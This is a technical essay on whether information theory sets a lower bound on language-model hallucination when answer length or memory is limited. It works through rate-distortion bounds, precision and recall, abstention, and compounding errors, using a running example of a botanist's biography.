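# Is there an information-theoretic floor on hallucination when answer length is limited?

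## The question and the information theory it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting the next word. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it sounds plausible and the model presents it as fact. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, includes proofs of limits on how accurately anyone can reproduce a body of facts from a given number of binary digits. Such limits seem relevant to hallucination when answer length is limited, because an answer may be too short to hold the truth or so long that the model runs out of true things to say. In either case there might be a floor on hallucination, meaning an error rate that no method can get below under stated assumptions.

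Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known botanist, first in 50 words and then in 500. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time averaged about 35 facts in 155 words, as counted by annotators. At that density, the 50-word version makes about 11 claims and the 500-word version about 110. The short version has to leave out most of the botanist's life, and compression can introduce errors, such as merging two university posts into one. If the model holds only thirty facts about the botanist, it has to guess the other eighty claims in the long version. At either length, the model may also have the birth year wrong.

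### False claims and missing ones

Min and colleagues count atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Atomic claims" is a more accurate name, since some of them are false. "She was born in Graz in 1871" makes two atomic claims, a place and a year, and one can be wrong while the other is right. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported and unsupported information. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that are true.

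The choice between counting answers and counting claims matters more as answers get longer. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count an answer as a hallucination if it contains at least one false claim. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. Then 43% of 11-claim answers and 99.6% of 110-claim answers contain a false claim, although on average 95% of claims are true at both lengths. The same model's measured hallucination rate can therefore rise steeply with length or stay flat, depending on whether we count answers or claims.

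Whether a claim is false also depends on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues ask every evaluator to name a reference world (a source document, a database, the real world) and to mark each claim as true, false or unknown against it. They also separate "X is true" from "X is likely true", so that a hedge does not count as a flat assertion. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines extrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the user's input, so a faithful repetition of outdated training text does not count as a hallucination, even though it is false. The definition in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), "plausible but false statements generated by language models", works better for a question about floors because it leaves out the training data, whose contents can then be treated as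 a possible cause of error.

Evaluators measure whether some source supports a claim, which is only a stand-in for truth. The results depend heavily on the source, so precision figures from different pipelines are best not compared. Min and colleagues' annotators checked claims against Wikipedia and found 58% precision for ChatGPT. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, ran an automatic check on biographies of the same 183 people, and GPT-4o-mini, a later model, scored 13%. The lower score probably reflects thinner evidence rather than a much worse model. The reference sets for these biographies averaged 11.4 facts per person, and far more claims were judged unsupported than contradicted.

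Precision also does not measure omissions, the true and relevant facts that an answer leaves out. Jafari and colleagues therefore also measure recall, the share of the relevant reference facts that the answer covers. *LongRecall* (2025), a method for scoring long texts, uses the same ratio.

An invented example about the botanist shows why false claims and omissions should be counted separately. Suppose the record contains 100 relevant facts. The short biography makes 11 claims, 10 of them true, so its precision is 91% and its recall is 10%. The long one makes 110 claims, of which 66 are true and match 66 different facts, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 66%. If false claims and omissions are added together, the short biography has 91 errors and the long one has 78, so the long biography scores better even though it contains 44 false claims and the short one contains only one. Readers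 would probably disagree with that ranking, because someone who finds no mention of a doctorate can look it up, but someone who reads about a doctorate that never happened has no reason to check.

Scoring precision alone has the opposite problem. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Models do leave a lot out. On one of Jafari and colleagues' three prompt sets, six models had precision between 20% and 33% and recall between 4% and 9%. On another set, however, three of the six had higher recall than precision.

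A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer a question or to make a particular claim. A question can then be answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or left unanswered. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini answered correctly 22% of the time, answered incorrectly 26%, and abstained 52%. The older o4-mini answered correctly 24% of the time, answered incorrectly 75%, and abstained 1%. The two models are almost equally accurate, but o4-mini gave about three times as many wrong answers.

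Abstention and omission overlap, but they are not the same. A model that declines a question that has an answer omits that answer, but the 50-word biography also omits many facts that the model could have stated correctly. Abstaining can also leave a task unfinished. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent that cannot find the "Submit" button on a web page and reports that it is unsure. The agent makes no false claim, but the form is still not submitted.

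### Bits, and what one thing reveals about another

All the limits are measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon measured the information in a choice among M equally likely messages as log2 M, using a name for the unit that J. W. Tukey had suggested. A fair coin flip carries 1 bit, a wheel with ten positions stores about 3.32 bits, and a birthday, one day out of 365, carries about 8.5 bits. Shannon considered meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem, which is to reproduce at one place a message selected at another, so a false sentence takes up as many bits as a true one. An error in reproduction becomes a hallucination only when a model asserts the result.

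Entropy extends the measure to outcomes that are not equally likely. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log2 p. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains this as the average surprise of a draw. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than half that of a fair coin, because its outcome is more predictable.

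Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the botanist studied under one of ten professors, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3.32 bits. A letter in an archive then narrows the field to two, which leaves 1 bit. The mutual information between the letter and the professor is the difference, 2.32 bits. In general, it is the entropy before minus the entropy that remains afterwards (the conditional entropy), or I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It is zero when the two things are unrelated.

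If a journalist who has seen only the letter writes a summary of it, the summary can hold at most 2.32 bits about the professor, however carefully it is written. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y) when X influences Z only through Y. Most of the floors in this subject rest on this inequality, because a language model that answers without looking anything up is in the same position as the journalist.

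The last tool, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for the same outcomes. Its formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ p log2(p/q), and it is zero only when P and Q agree. Suppose a model judges candidate claims about the botanist and accepts 90% of the true ones (its recall) and 50% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). The divergence between these two acceptance patterns is 0.53 bits. If the false-positive rate falls to 10% at the same recall, the divergence rises to 2.54 bits, because the model separates true claims from false ones better. The order of P and Q also matters, so exchanging the 90% and the 50% changes the divergence from 0.53 to 0.74 bits.

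### The price of a given error rate

Reproducing a source perfectly often takes more bits than are available, so it helps to know how many bits are needed if some error is allowed. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits per symbol (the rate) needed to describe a source with an average error (the distortion) of at most D. Here, the error is the share of symbols that come out wrong. In the textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) express R(D) as the smallest mutual information between the original and its reproduction, over all ways of producing the reproduction that keep the average error at or below D. Their central theorem shows that codes exist with rates as close to R(D) as one likes, and that no code can meet the same error limit at a lower rate.

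Krishnamachari gives the smallest possible example, in which someone flips two fair coins and may pass on one bit. The obvious scheme reports the first coin and lets the listener guess the second. It uses half a bit per coin and gets a quarter of the coins wrong on average. For a fair coin the function is R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities D and 1 − D. At an error of 25% this is 0.189 bits per coin, so the obvious scheme uses more than twice the theoretical minimum. No scheme does better with only two coins, and the saving appears only when one describes a long run of coins together. Lower bounds based on R(D) still hold for short runs, because no scheme can use fewer bits per coin than R(D) at the same error.

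Facts usually have more than two candidate answers. For a fact with K equally likely answers, where any wrong answer counts as one error, the function is

R(D) = log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1),

for D between 0 and 1 − 1/K. The terms have a plain reading. Full accuracy costs log2 K bits per fact. A description with errors in it saves the cost of its own correction, which would have two parts: a list of which answers are wrong, at h(D) bits per fact, and for each wrong one the right choice among the K − 1 others. With K = 2 the last term vanishes and the coin formula returns. The expression also equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between being right with probability 1 − D and being right by luck, with probability 1/K. Accuracy costs bits in proportion to its distance from guessing, measured in that way.

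For ten professors the prices are these:

| Share of answers wrong | Bits needed per fact |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 |
| 10% | 2.54 |
| 25% | 1.72 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 65% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0 |

The bottom row is blind guessing, which is right one time in ten and needs no information. The curve falls fastest near zero errors. Going from no errors to 10% errors reduces the information needed by 0.78 bits, while going from 65% to 90% reduces it by only 0.33 bits.

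A third of a bit is useless for a single fact, but it can reduce errors when many facts are encoded together. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, compute a case with 160 bits for 500 ten-way facts, or 0.32 bits each, and the lowest possible error is 65.3%. A code could reach roughly this error rate if the sender and receiver agreed in advance on a list of 2^160 complete answer sheets, each filled in at random. The sender would use the 160 bits to identify the sheet closest to the truth. A typical sheet gets 10% of the answers right, but the best of so many gets about 35%. Using the same bits to store 48 facts exactly and guessing the other 452 would leave about 81% wrong. However, a receiver using the best sheet can't tell which third of it is correct, whereas one with 48 stored facts can tell them from the guesses. This difference becomes important when the receiver can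 decline to answer.

These figures assume that the answers are equally likely and independent, so knowing one fact doesn't help predict another. Real facts have more structure. A botanist's birthplace, for example, is a fair guide to the language of her papers. Wang and colleagues therefore call their version a null model, with all such shortcuts removed. The formula also requires an answer to every question and treats all errors as equally bad, so a blank is penalized as much as a false answer.

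### Three budgets and two kinds of limit

Limits on bits can apply to a model's input, its memory or the length of its answer, and the terms "rate" and "capacity" do not always refer to the same limit across papers. For instance, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, derive a rate-distortion trade-off in which the rate is the length of a shortened prompt relative to the original. This rate limits what goes into the model, not how much the model remembers or how long its answer can be.

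For a model that answers from memory, the botanist's professor has to travel from the world into the training data, from there into the model's stored numbers, and from those into the answer. By the data-processing inequality the information about the professor can only shrink along the way:

I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; memory) ≤ I(fact; training data).

A search engine breaks the chain, because it gives the answer a route to the fact that bypasses the model's memory.

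The information in the training data sets the outermost limit on a model's accuracy. If the data narrow ten professors to two equally likely ones, a model that must name somebody is wrong at least half the time, however large it is. If the data never mention the matter, it is wrong at least 90% of the time. For a birthday that appears nowhere in the data, the error rate is 364 in 365. In general, a forced answer is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/K when K equally likely candidates remain. The open question is whether a model that may decline to answer must still make some of these errors, and whether training on such data pushes it to guess.

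The memory budget is the number of bits the model holds about a given set of facts. With B bits for M facts, each fact gets B/M bits on average. The K-answer formula converts that average into a minimum error, which Wang and colleagues prove for facts the model has seen in training. More training data about the botanist would not lower this minimum. The precise question is how low the error on M seen facts can go with B bits, both when the model must answer every question and when it may decline some.

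The length of an answer also limits how much information it can carry. A text of L words from a vocabulary of V words can take V^L forms, so it carries at most L log2 V bits. For 50 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 780 bits, and ordinary prose carries far less because most strings of words are not sentences. The limit applies to each answer separately, and a larger memory or better training data does not raise it.

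"Limited length" can mean either a maximum or a minimum, however, and a request such as "write a 500-word biography" tends to mean both. A minimum can be set in words or in claims. Suppose the botanist's biography must make N different claims, but the model has stored fewer than N facts about her. The question is then how many of the N claims must be false, and whether the model can meet the requirement with padding, hedges or claims so vague that they are almost certain to be true.

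A length cap sets only a maximum, so under a cap of L words the model may stop early, leave out whatever it doubts, or write nothing. We therefore have to specify which kind of error we mean. We can ask how high recall can be in an answer of at most L words, or whether every such answer must contain a false claim.

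## What a limit on answer length does by itself

Suppose a model has stored every fact about the botanist correctly, so that only the length of its answer limits it. An answer of b bits can take at most 2^b forms. If the question has K equally likely values and the answer must name one of them, the model can answer correctly for at most 2^b of those values, so its probability of being right is at most 2^b/K. With one bit for ten professors, the model can name only two of them and will be right at most 20% of the time. The minimum error rate is therefore 80%, compared with 42% under the rate-distortion function at one bit per fact, which is lower because that function allows many facts to be encoded together, while here there is only one.

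This bound hardly ever matters for real questions. A birth date within a century is one of about 36,500 days, which is 15.2 bits. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) puts the vocabulary of a standard collection of news articles at about 100,000 tokens. One token from a vocabulary of that size can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a single token could in principle name the date, and the 780 bits of a 50-word answer could hold 51 birth dates. Plain English is less compact than such a code, and a date takes several tokens, but one fact still fits into a very short answer. A length limit starts to matter when the user wants many facts at once, or something long in itself, such as a list of every species the botanist named.

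Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a more general floor from the same capacity. It concerns the probability that a model's output fails to match a reference answer within some tolerance, which is at least

(H(Y) − log2 2N) / (L log2 V) − R*.

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the reference answer, N is the largest number of reference answers that a single output can match, and L log2 V is the capacity of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. R* is the share of the uncertainty about the reference answer that the model's input removes. For a birth date in five tokens and an input that gives no information about the date, the floor is 17%, while a blind guess fails over 99.99% of the time. If the input determines the answer, R* is 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, because the reference answer also has to fit into L tokens, so the floor is then below zero at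 every length and the bound rules out no failure rate. A true output can also fail to match, as when a biography gives ten true facts other than those in the reference.

### A limit for summaries

Summaries are the usual case of wanting many facts in few words. Arda and Yener consider a source of texts T, a summary S of each text, and a distortion d(S,T), which is any non-negative number that measures how dissimilar the two are. The rate R is the length of the summary as a share of the length of the text. Their summarizer rate-distortion function is

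R_S(D) = min I(S;T | ℓ(T)) / L̄,

where ℓ(T) is the length of a text, L̄ is the average length, and the minimum is over all ways of writing summaries whose average distortion is at most D. They take logarithms to the base of the alphabet size, so that one letter of summary carries at most one unit of information. Their theorem is that no summarizer with average distortion D can have a rate below R_S(D).

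The proof follows the classical one for data compression. Take n independent texts. At rate R, their summaries total n L̄ R letters on average, so the entropy of the summaries is at most n L̄ R. The information they contain about the texts is at most this entropy. Because the texts are independent, that information is at least the sum of what each summary contains about its own text. By the definition of R_S, each summary contains, on average over texts, at least L̄ times the value of R_S at that summary's distortion. R_S is convex, so the average of these values is at least R_S at the average distortion. Together, these steps give n L̄ R ≥ n L̄ R_S(D), so R ≥ R_S(D). This proof assumes summaries of an exact length. If the summarizer may stop short of the cap, the bound loosens by 1/(n L̄), which is negligible over many texts.

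Their worked example has four equally likely texts and four possible summaries, with these distortions:

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With one letter (a rate of 0.25), the best summarizer writes 0 for the first text and 1 for the other three, and its average distortion is 0.75. With two letters it can write 00 for the last two texts, which lowers the distortion to 0.25. With three letters the distortion is zero. A summarizer that writes 0 for every text has a distortion of 1.5 and reveals nothing, so R_S(1.5) is zero.

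A summarizer with zero distortion has to give each text its own summary. That summary gives 2 bits of information about a four-letter text, so R_S(0) is 0.5. The actual summarizer needs a rate of 0.75 because the only summary of 0111 with zero distortion is 111, which has three letters. In data compression, any short label could replace 111, but people read the summary itself, so its form matters as well as its length.

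Nothing in this example is true or false, and the distortion that Arda and Yener use on real news articles doesn't measure truth either. They turn each article and each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and take the squared distance between the two. A summary that leaves out a court's verdict and a summary that reverses it both differ from the article, and the one that leaves it out could easily be farther away. Their curve is a plausible lower bound for the three summarizers they tested, except near zero distortion, where it rises to infinity even though copying the whole article achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1. But it is a lower bound on dissimilarity, all of which could come from omissions.

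*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring omissions directly. It plots the length of a summary in words against the share of questions about the document that the summary cannot answer, but the caption to its example curve calls this share "the percentage of questions answered incorrectly". The two descriptions agree only if a missing answer counts as a wrong one, and the effect of a length limit looks very different if it doesn't.

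### Leaving blanks

Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, study a distortion measure that separates blanks from errors. A right value costs nothing, a blank costs a fixed amount, and a wrong value costs infinitely much, so no acceptable scheme ever makes an error. For K equally likely values, if a share D of the answers may be blank, the fewest bits per fact are

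R = (1 − D) log2 K.

An answer can reach this rate by stating the first (1 − D)M of M facts in full, at log2 K bits each, and then stopping. No scheme can do better. Someone who has read the answer has no uncertainty about the stated facts, because the values are never wrong, and at most log2 K bits of uncertainty about each fact left blank. The remaining uncertainty therefore averages at most D log2 K bits per fact, so the answer must have supplied at least the other (1 − D) log2 K.

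If an answer covering M facts is capped at b bits and each fact takes log2 K bits to state, the model has to leave a share 1 − b/(M log2 K) of the facts blank, or none if the cap exceeds M log2 K bits. This share never exceeds 1, so every cap permits an answer with no false claims, even a cap of zero bits, where the model leaves every fact blank.

In the earlier example of 160 bits for 500 ten-way facts, or 0.32 bits each, a model that had to answer every question got at least 65% of them wrong. If it may leave blanks, it can state 48 facts, about 10% of the total, and get none wrong. Forcing it to answer everything yields more right answers, about 173, but also 327 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the forced answers score higher only when c is below about 0.38.

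The same comparison for larger budgets, still with ten candidates per fact, looks like this:

| Bits per fact | Lowest share wrong, with no blanks | Lowest share blank, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.74 | 50% | 78% |
| 1.72 | 25% | 48% |
| 2.54 | 10% | 24% |
| 3.32 | 0% | 0% |

At every budget below the full 3.32 bits per fact, the share of errors is smaller than the share of blanks. The scheme with errors therefore always scores better under a rule that penalizes blanks and errors equally. The ratio of blanks to errors is largest when the budget is only slightly too small. For example, 2.54 bits per fact allow either 10% errors or 24% blanks.

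The figure of 48 facts depends on the writer and the reader having agreed in advance which facts come first. A writer who instead picks the most interesting facts has to label each one, and a label that singles out one fact in 500 adds about 9 bits, which leaves room for only 13 facts. Ordinary prose has this overhead too, because "she studied under" takes up space before the professor's name appears. The overhead causes more omissions but no false claims.

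Hedging is an alternative to leaving a blank. Kostina and Verdú analyze it with logarithmic loss, in which the answer is a set of probabilities and the penalty is log2(1/p), where p is the probability given to the truth. The fewest bits needed are again the entropy minus the permitted loss. "One of these two professors" takes 2.32 bits and leaves 1 bit of doubt, while the full name takes 3.32 bits and leaves none. A hedge saves exactly as many bits as it leaves in doubt, so vague answers convey no more information under a given cap than a mixture of plain statements and blanks. A flat assertion of the wrong professor gives the truth a probability of zero, so its penalty is infinite here as well.

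### When the true answer is the longer one

A length limit can still do harm when a false reply fits within it and every adequate true reply is too long. Suppose a user asks whether the botanist has stopped falsifying her specimens, and allows only "yes" or "no". If she never falsified any, both answers imply something false, and the true reply "She never falsified any" takes four words. The model could avoid this by staying silent, but not if the format accepts only those two words.

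The remedy, adding "the question is mistaken" as an eleventh option to the ten professors, raises the information needed for a full answer from 3.32 to at most 3.46 bits. But English has no standard short word for this option, so a correction usually takes a sentence. This may partly explain why instructions to be concise made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025).

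A length limit can also cut off a qualification. For example, an answer may have room for "A colleague accused her of plagiarism" but not for "and an inquiry cleared her." Every atomic claim in the short version is true, so it contains no hallucination as defined here, but it still misleads the reader.

Length matters for a different reason when the model has to work out the answer in writing. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tried 31 prompts on three sets of mathematics problems. The prompts ranged from "think step-by-step" to limits on the number of words, letters or steps. On one multiple-choice set, GPT-4o got 42% right when it gave only the final answer, in about 10 tokens. It got 81% right in 586 tokens when it reasoned step by step,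 and 79% in 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar.

Lee and colleagues found that individual problems have something close to a threshold length, which they call the problem's token complexity. Responses longer than the threshold were mostly right and shorter ones mostly wrong, whatever the style of reasoning. This rule classified 90% to 97% of the outcomes correctly, but Lee and colleagues had fitted each threshold to those same outcomes.

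The thresholds give an upper bound on accuracy for any average number of tokens per problem. The best plan is to solve the problems with the lowest token complexity first, spending exactly as many tokens as each one needs, until the budget runs out. Suppose four problems need 20, 40, 100 and 400 tokens, and the budget averages 40 tokens per problem, or 160 in total. The budget covers the first three problems under the best plan, but only the first two under a flat limit of 40 tokens each. By this bound, the models could have shortened their responses by a factor of 2.6 to 11.2 without losing accuracy, depending on the model and the problem set. The instruction "be concise" shortened them by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. Reaching the bound would require knowing in advance how hard each problem is, and Lee and colleagues doubt that any practical prompt will reach it.

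Token complexity is a different kind of limit from 2^b/K. The final answer to a multiple-choice problem is a single letter, which fits under almost any cap, and the model uses the other tokens for computation. The threshold also depends on the model. On a set of grade-school problems, it averaged 42 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two were almost equally accurate. A newer model or a prompt outside the 31 could lower it further, and it may not carry over to questions of fact, since Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics. Many current models also reason in a separate text before they answer, and a cap on the answer alone doesn't limit that text. A model with too few tokens to solve a problem could also leave the answer blank, which would earn no credit in Lee and colleagues' accuracy score but would avoid a false answer.

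### Answers that must reach a required length

A model that knows everything can meet a required length without error until it runs out of facts. For any other model, we can rank the possible claims from most to least likely to be true. If the answer must make n claims, its expected precision is the average of their probabilities of being true, which is highest for the first n claims on the list. This holds even if the errors are linked, because the expected number of false claims is always the sum of the individual error probabilities.

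Take six claims about the botanist with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50:

| Claims made | Probability of the claim just added | Best expected precision | Expected false claims | Chance that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.980 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.963 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.26 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.888 | 0.56 | 53% |
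| 6 | 0.50 | 0.823 | 1.06 | 27% |

As an answer gets longer, its precision falls more slowly than the accuracy of the added claims. Going from four claims to six lowers precision by 11 percentage points, to 82%, but each of the two new claims has on average a 40% chance of being false. A reader who sees a precision of 82% might not guess that the last claim has only a 50% chance of being true. Researchers call the decline in precision "facts exhaustion" when an answer outgrows what the model knows well.

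If the answer must make n claims from the list, the expected share of false ones has a floor of 1 minus the average of the n highest probabilities. This floor depends on the model's knowledge, and length only determines how far down the list the answer must go. If the model has thirty certain facts about the botanist and its guesses are right one time in ten, a 30-claim biography can be entirely true, but a 110-claim biography will contain at most 38 true claims on average, a precision of 35%.

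The floor also depends on the list being fixed, and a model can often add to it. A minimum of 500 words imposes no floor, because the model can repeat itself or state obvious facts, such as that the botanist had parents. It can also replace "born in 1871" with "born in the nineteenth century", which is much more likely to be true but much less informative. The floor applies again only if every claim has to be new, relevant and specific.

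To reach the best precision, the model also has to rank its claims correctly. If it picked at random from the six claims in the table, its expected precision would be 0.823 at every length, so a cap would not improve it. A chronological biography has a similar weakness, since it tends to begin with the birth year even when the model has low confidence in it. A flat curve of precision against length can therefore mean that a model has equal confidence in all its claims, or that their order is unrelated to its confidence.

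### The chance of a flawless answer

For users who need every claim to be true, the last column of the table matters more than precision. If each of n claims is false with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 5% and 20 claims, this is 36%.

The same formula underlies a well-known argument that language models are unsuited to long texts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and this probability approaches zero as the text gets longer.

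If errors aren't independent, the error rate of single claims does very little to determine how many answers are flawless. Suppose again that each of 20 claims is false 5% of the time. If the model confuses the botanist with her sister in 5% of its answers and gets every claim in those answers wrong, 95% of its answers are flawless. If instead every answer contains exactly one false claim, in a random position, no answers are flawless. Both cases average one false claim per answer, and the formula's 36% lies between these extremes.

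*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) recommends the formula only as an aid to intuition. It points out that one misread instruction early in a response can spoil everything that depends on it, and suggests that this clustering of errors can push the chance of a flawless answer below the formula's value. That is true only if the early mistake raises the overall error rate. At a fixed error rate, clustering makes flawless answers more common, because the same number of errors falls into fewer answers.

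Treating errors as independent is sometimes a good approximation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) counts errors in long additions at a type of carrying step that models often get wrong. For some models, the results fit a constant probability p of failing at each such step, independently of earlier steps, so the probability of getting all n right is (1 − p)^n. The steps in an addition are far more alike than the claims in a biography, so the fit is weak evidence about factual writing.

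Arbuzov and colleagues object to the other half of the formula, the assumption that every token is equally risky. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and they propose to treat these key tokens separately:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a uniform error rate of 1% leaves a 0.004% chance of a correct text. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others carry none, the chance is 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues further suggest that k grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, in which case long texts lose little reliability. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one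 benchmark. The idea that k levels off may suit a long argument that rests on a few decisions. It suits a biography badly, because each new claim brings at least one more name, date or place that can be wrong, so k grows with the number of claims.

Majumdar proves that the chance of an acceptable output decays exponentially with length, without assuming independence between steps. The proof assumes that, as long as the output is still acceptable, each next token has at least a probability ε of making it unacceptable. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most e^(−εL), which is 37% for ε = 0.05 and L = 20, almost the same as under independence. The result depends on the risk never falling below ε, but a model takes practically no risk when it completes a word it has already begun or restates something it has established.

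A length limit still helps a user who needs an answer with no errors, provided that the model drops its least certain claims first. If the errors are independent, cutting the six claims in the table to two raises the chance of an error-free answer from 27% to 96%. The shorter answer omits four claims, of which about three would have been true.

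## How limited memory produces false answers about facts the model has seen

A model can get the botanist's birth year wrong even though the right year appeared in its training data. Three papers from 2026 use rate-distortion theory to explain such errors. In all three, the "rate" is the amount of memory per fact, and answer length plays no part.

### Lossy recall and missing coverage

Wang and colleagues consider N questions with K possible answers each. The right answers are random and independent of each other. In training, a model sees the right answers to M of the questions, and it keeps at most B bits of information about them. It then has to answer a question picked at random from all N, without looking anything up. Its error rate E satisfies

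E ≥ (M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate that r bits per fact allow. To find δ(r), one sets R(D) = r in the K-answer formula and solves for D. The product (M/N) δ(B/M) measures lossy recall, meaning errors on facts that the model saw but stored imperfectly. The rest of the expression measures missing coverage, meaning errors on questions whose answers the model never saw and can only guess.

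A memory of B bits has at most 2^B possible states, so it holds at most B bits of information about the M answers in the training data. The model answers the M training questions from this memory, so by the data-processing inequality its answers also contain at most B bits about the right ones. Because the right answers are independent, M answers with an average error of D must contain at least M × R(D) bits about them. So R(D) is at most B/M, and D is at least δ(B/M). Any reply to a question outside the training data is a guess, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. A random question comes from the training data with probability M/N, and weighting the two error rates accordingly gives the bound.

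Under these assumptions no higher floor can be proved, because for large M a rate-distortion code can bring the error on seen facts close to δ(B/M), and a model with such a code could guess at the unseen questions. The theorem does not count the memory needed to record which questions the model has seen, and counting it would only raise the floor. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find such a code, so a real model with B bits may do much worse.

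For 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and a memory of 160 bits, the bound gives these values:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Most right answers on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 49 | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 173 | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 426 | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 845 | 83.1% |

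With 50 facts, the memory is almost large enough, since full accuracy takes 3.32 bits per fact. With 2,000 facts, the model gets nearly four in five wrong, although it saw every one. Its overall error rate still falls, because it now has a little information about 1,950 questions on which it would otherwise have guessed. But users who ask about the original 50 facts are worse off, because the model now gets an average of 39 of them wrong, up from less than one.

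More memory reduces errors only on facts the model has seen. With 1,000 facts seen, raising the memory from 640 to 2,560 bits lowers the minimum error on those facts from 53% to 10%, but lowers the minimum error on all questions only from 83% to 74%. The model has to guess the other 4,000 answers, which it never saw, so the error on all questions stays at 72% or above however large the memory is.

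### Why more facts need not hurt

The 160-bit model could store 48 facts exactly instead of spreading its memory over everything it sees. Its error on all questions would then stay at 89.1% no matter how many more facts it saw. Wang and colleagues generalize this by letting the number of stored facts vary. Every option available with fewer facts is still available with more, so the lowest possible error can't rise as M grows. Additional training data then brings diminishing returns but doesn't harm a model that uses its memory optimally.

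In every row of the table after the top one, spreading the memory thinly still gives a lower total error than storing 48 facts, because the first fraction of a bit per fact removes the most errors. A model that gets credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones therefore does best by storing a little information about every fact. If it has seen all 5,000 facts, it can get 845 answers right this way, though it can't identify which ones are right, compared with about 543 if it stores 48 facts and guesses the rest.

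More data can raise the total error only if another factor contributes. For example, new facts might interfere with old ones during training, or users might ask mostly about the facts that compete for space.

Facts that follow from one another take up less memory. In a second version of the bound, each base fact determines the answers to c different questions through one-to-one rules that the model already knows. For instance, if the ten professors taught at ten different universities, the name of the botanist's professor also determines where she studied. If c is 10 and the memory is again 160 bits, 250 base facts determine the answers to 2,500 questions, and the lowest possible error on those questions is 53%, compared with 80% for 2,500 unrelated facts. The errors also come in groups, because a model that gets one base fact wrong gets all ten dependent answers wrong.

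### Telling true claims from plausible false ones

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study claims instead of questions. Out of u plausible claims, a random n are true. The model sees all n true claims in training and may treat every other claim as false, so its training covers every claim. It then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Computer scientists call this task membership testing and have long used compact data structures for it, such as the Bloom filter of 1970, which sometimes reports that an item is on a list when it isn't.

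Suppose a model has five bits to store the botanist's birthday. It could number the days of the year, divide the birthday's number by 32, and store the remainder. It would then accept any date with the same remainder. That always includes the true date, but also ten or eleven false ones, or about 2.9% of the 364 false dates. Storing the date exactly would take nine bits. For a fact with a million candidates, exact storage takes 20 bits, and a model with five bits would still accept about 3% of the false candidates, or more than 31,000.

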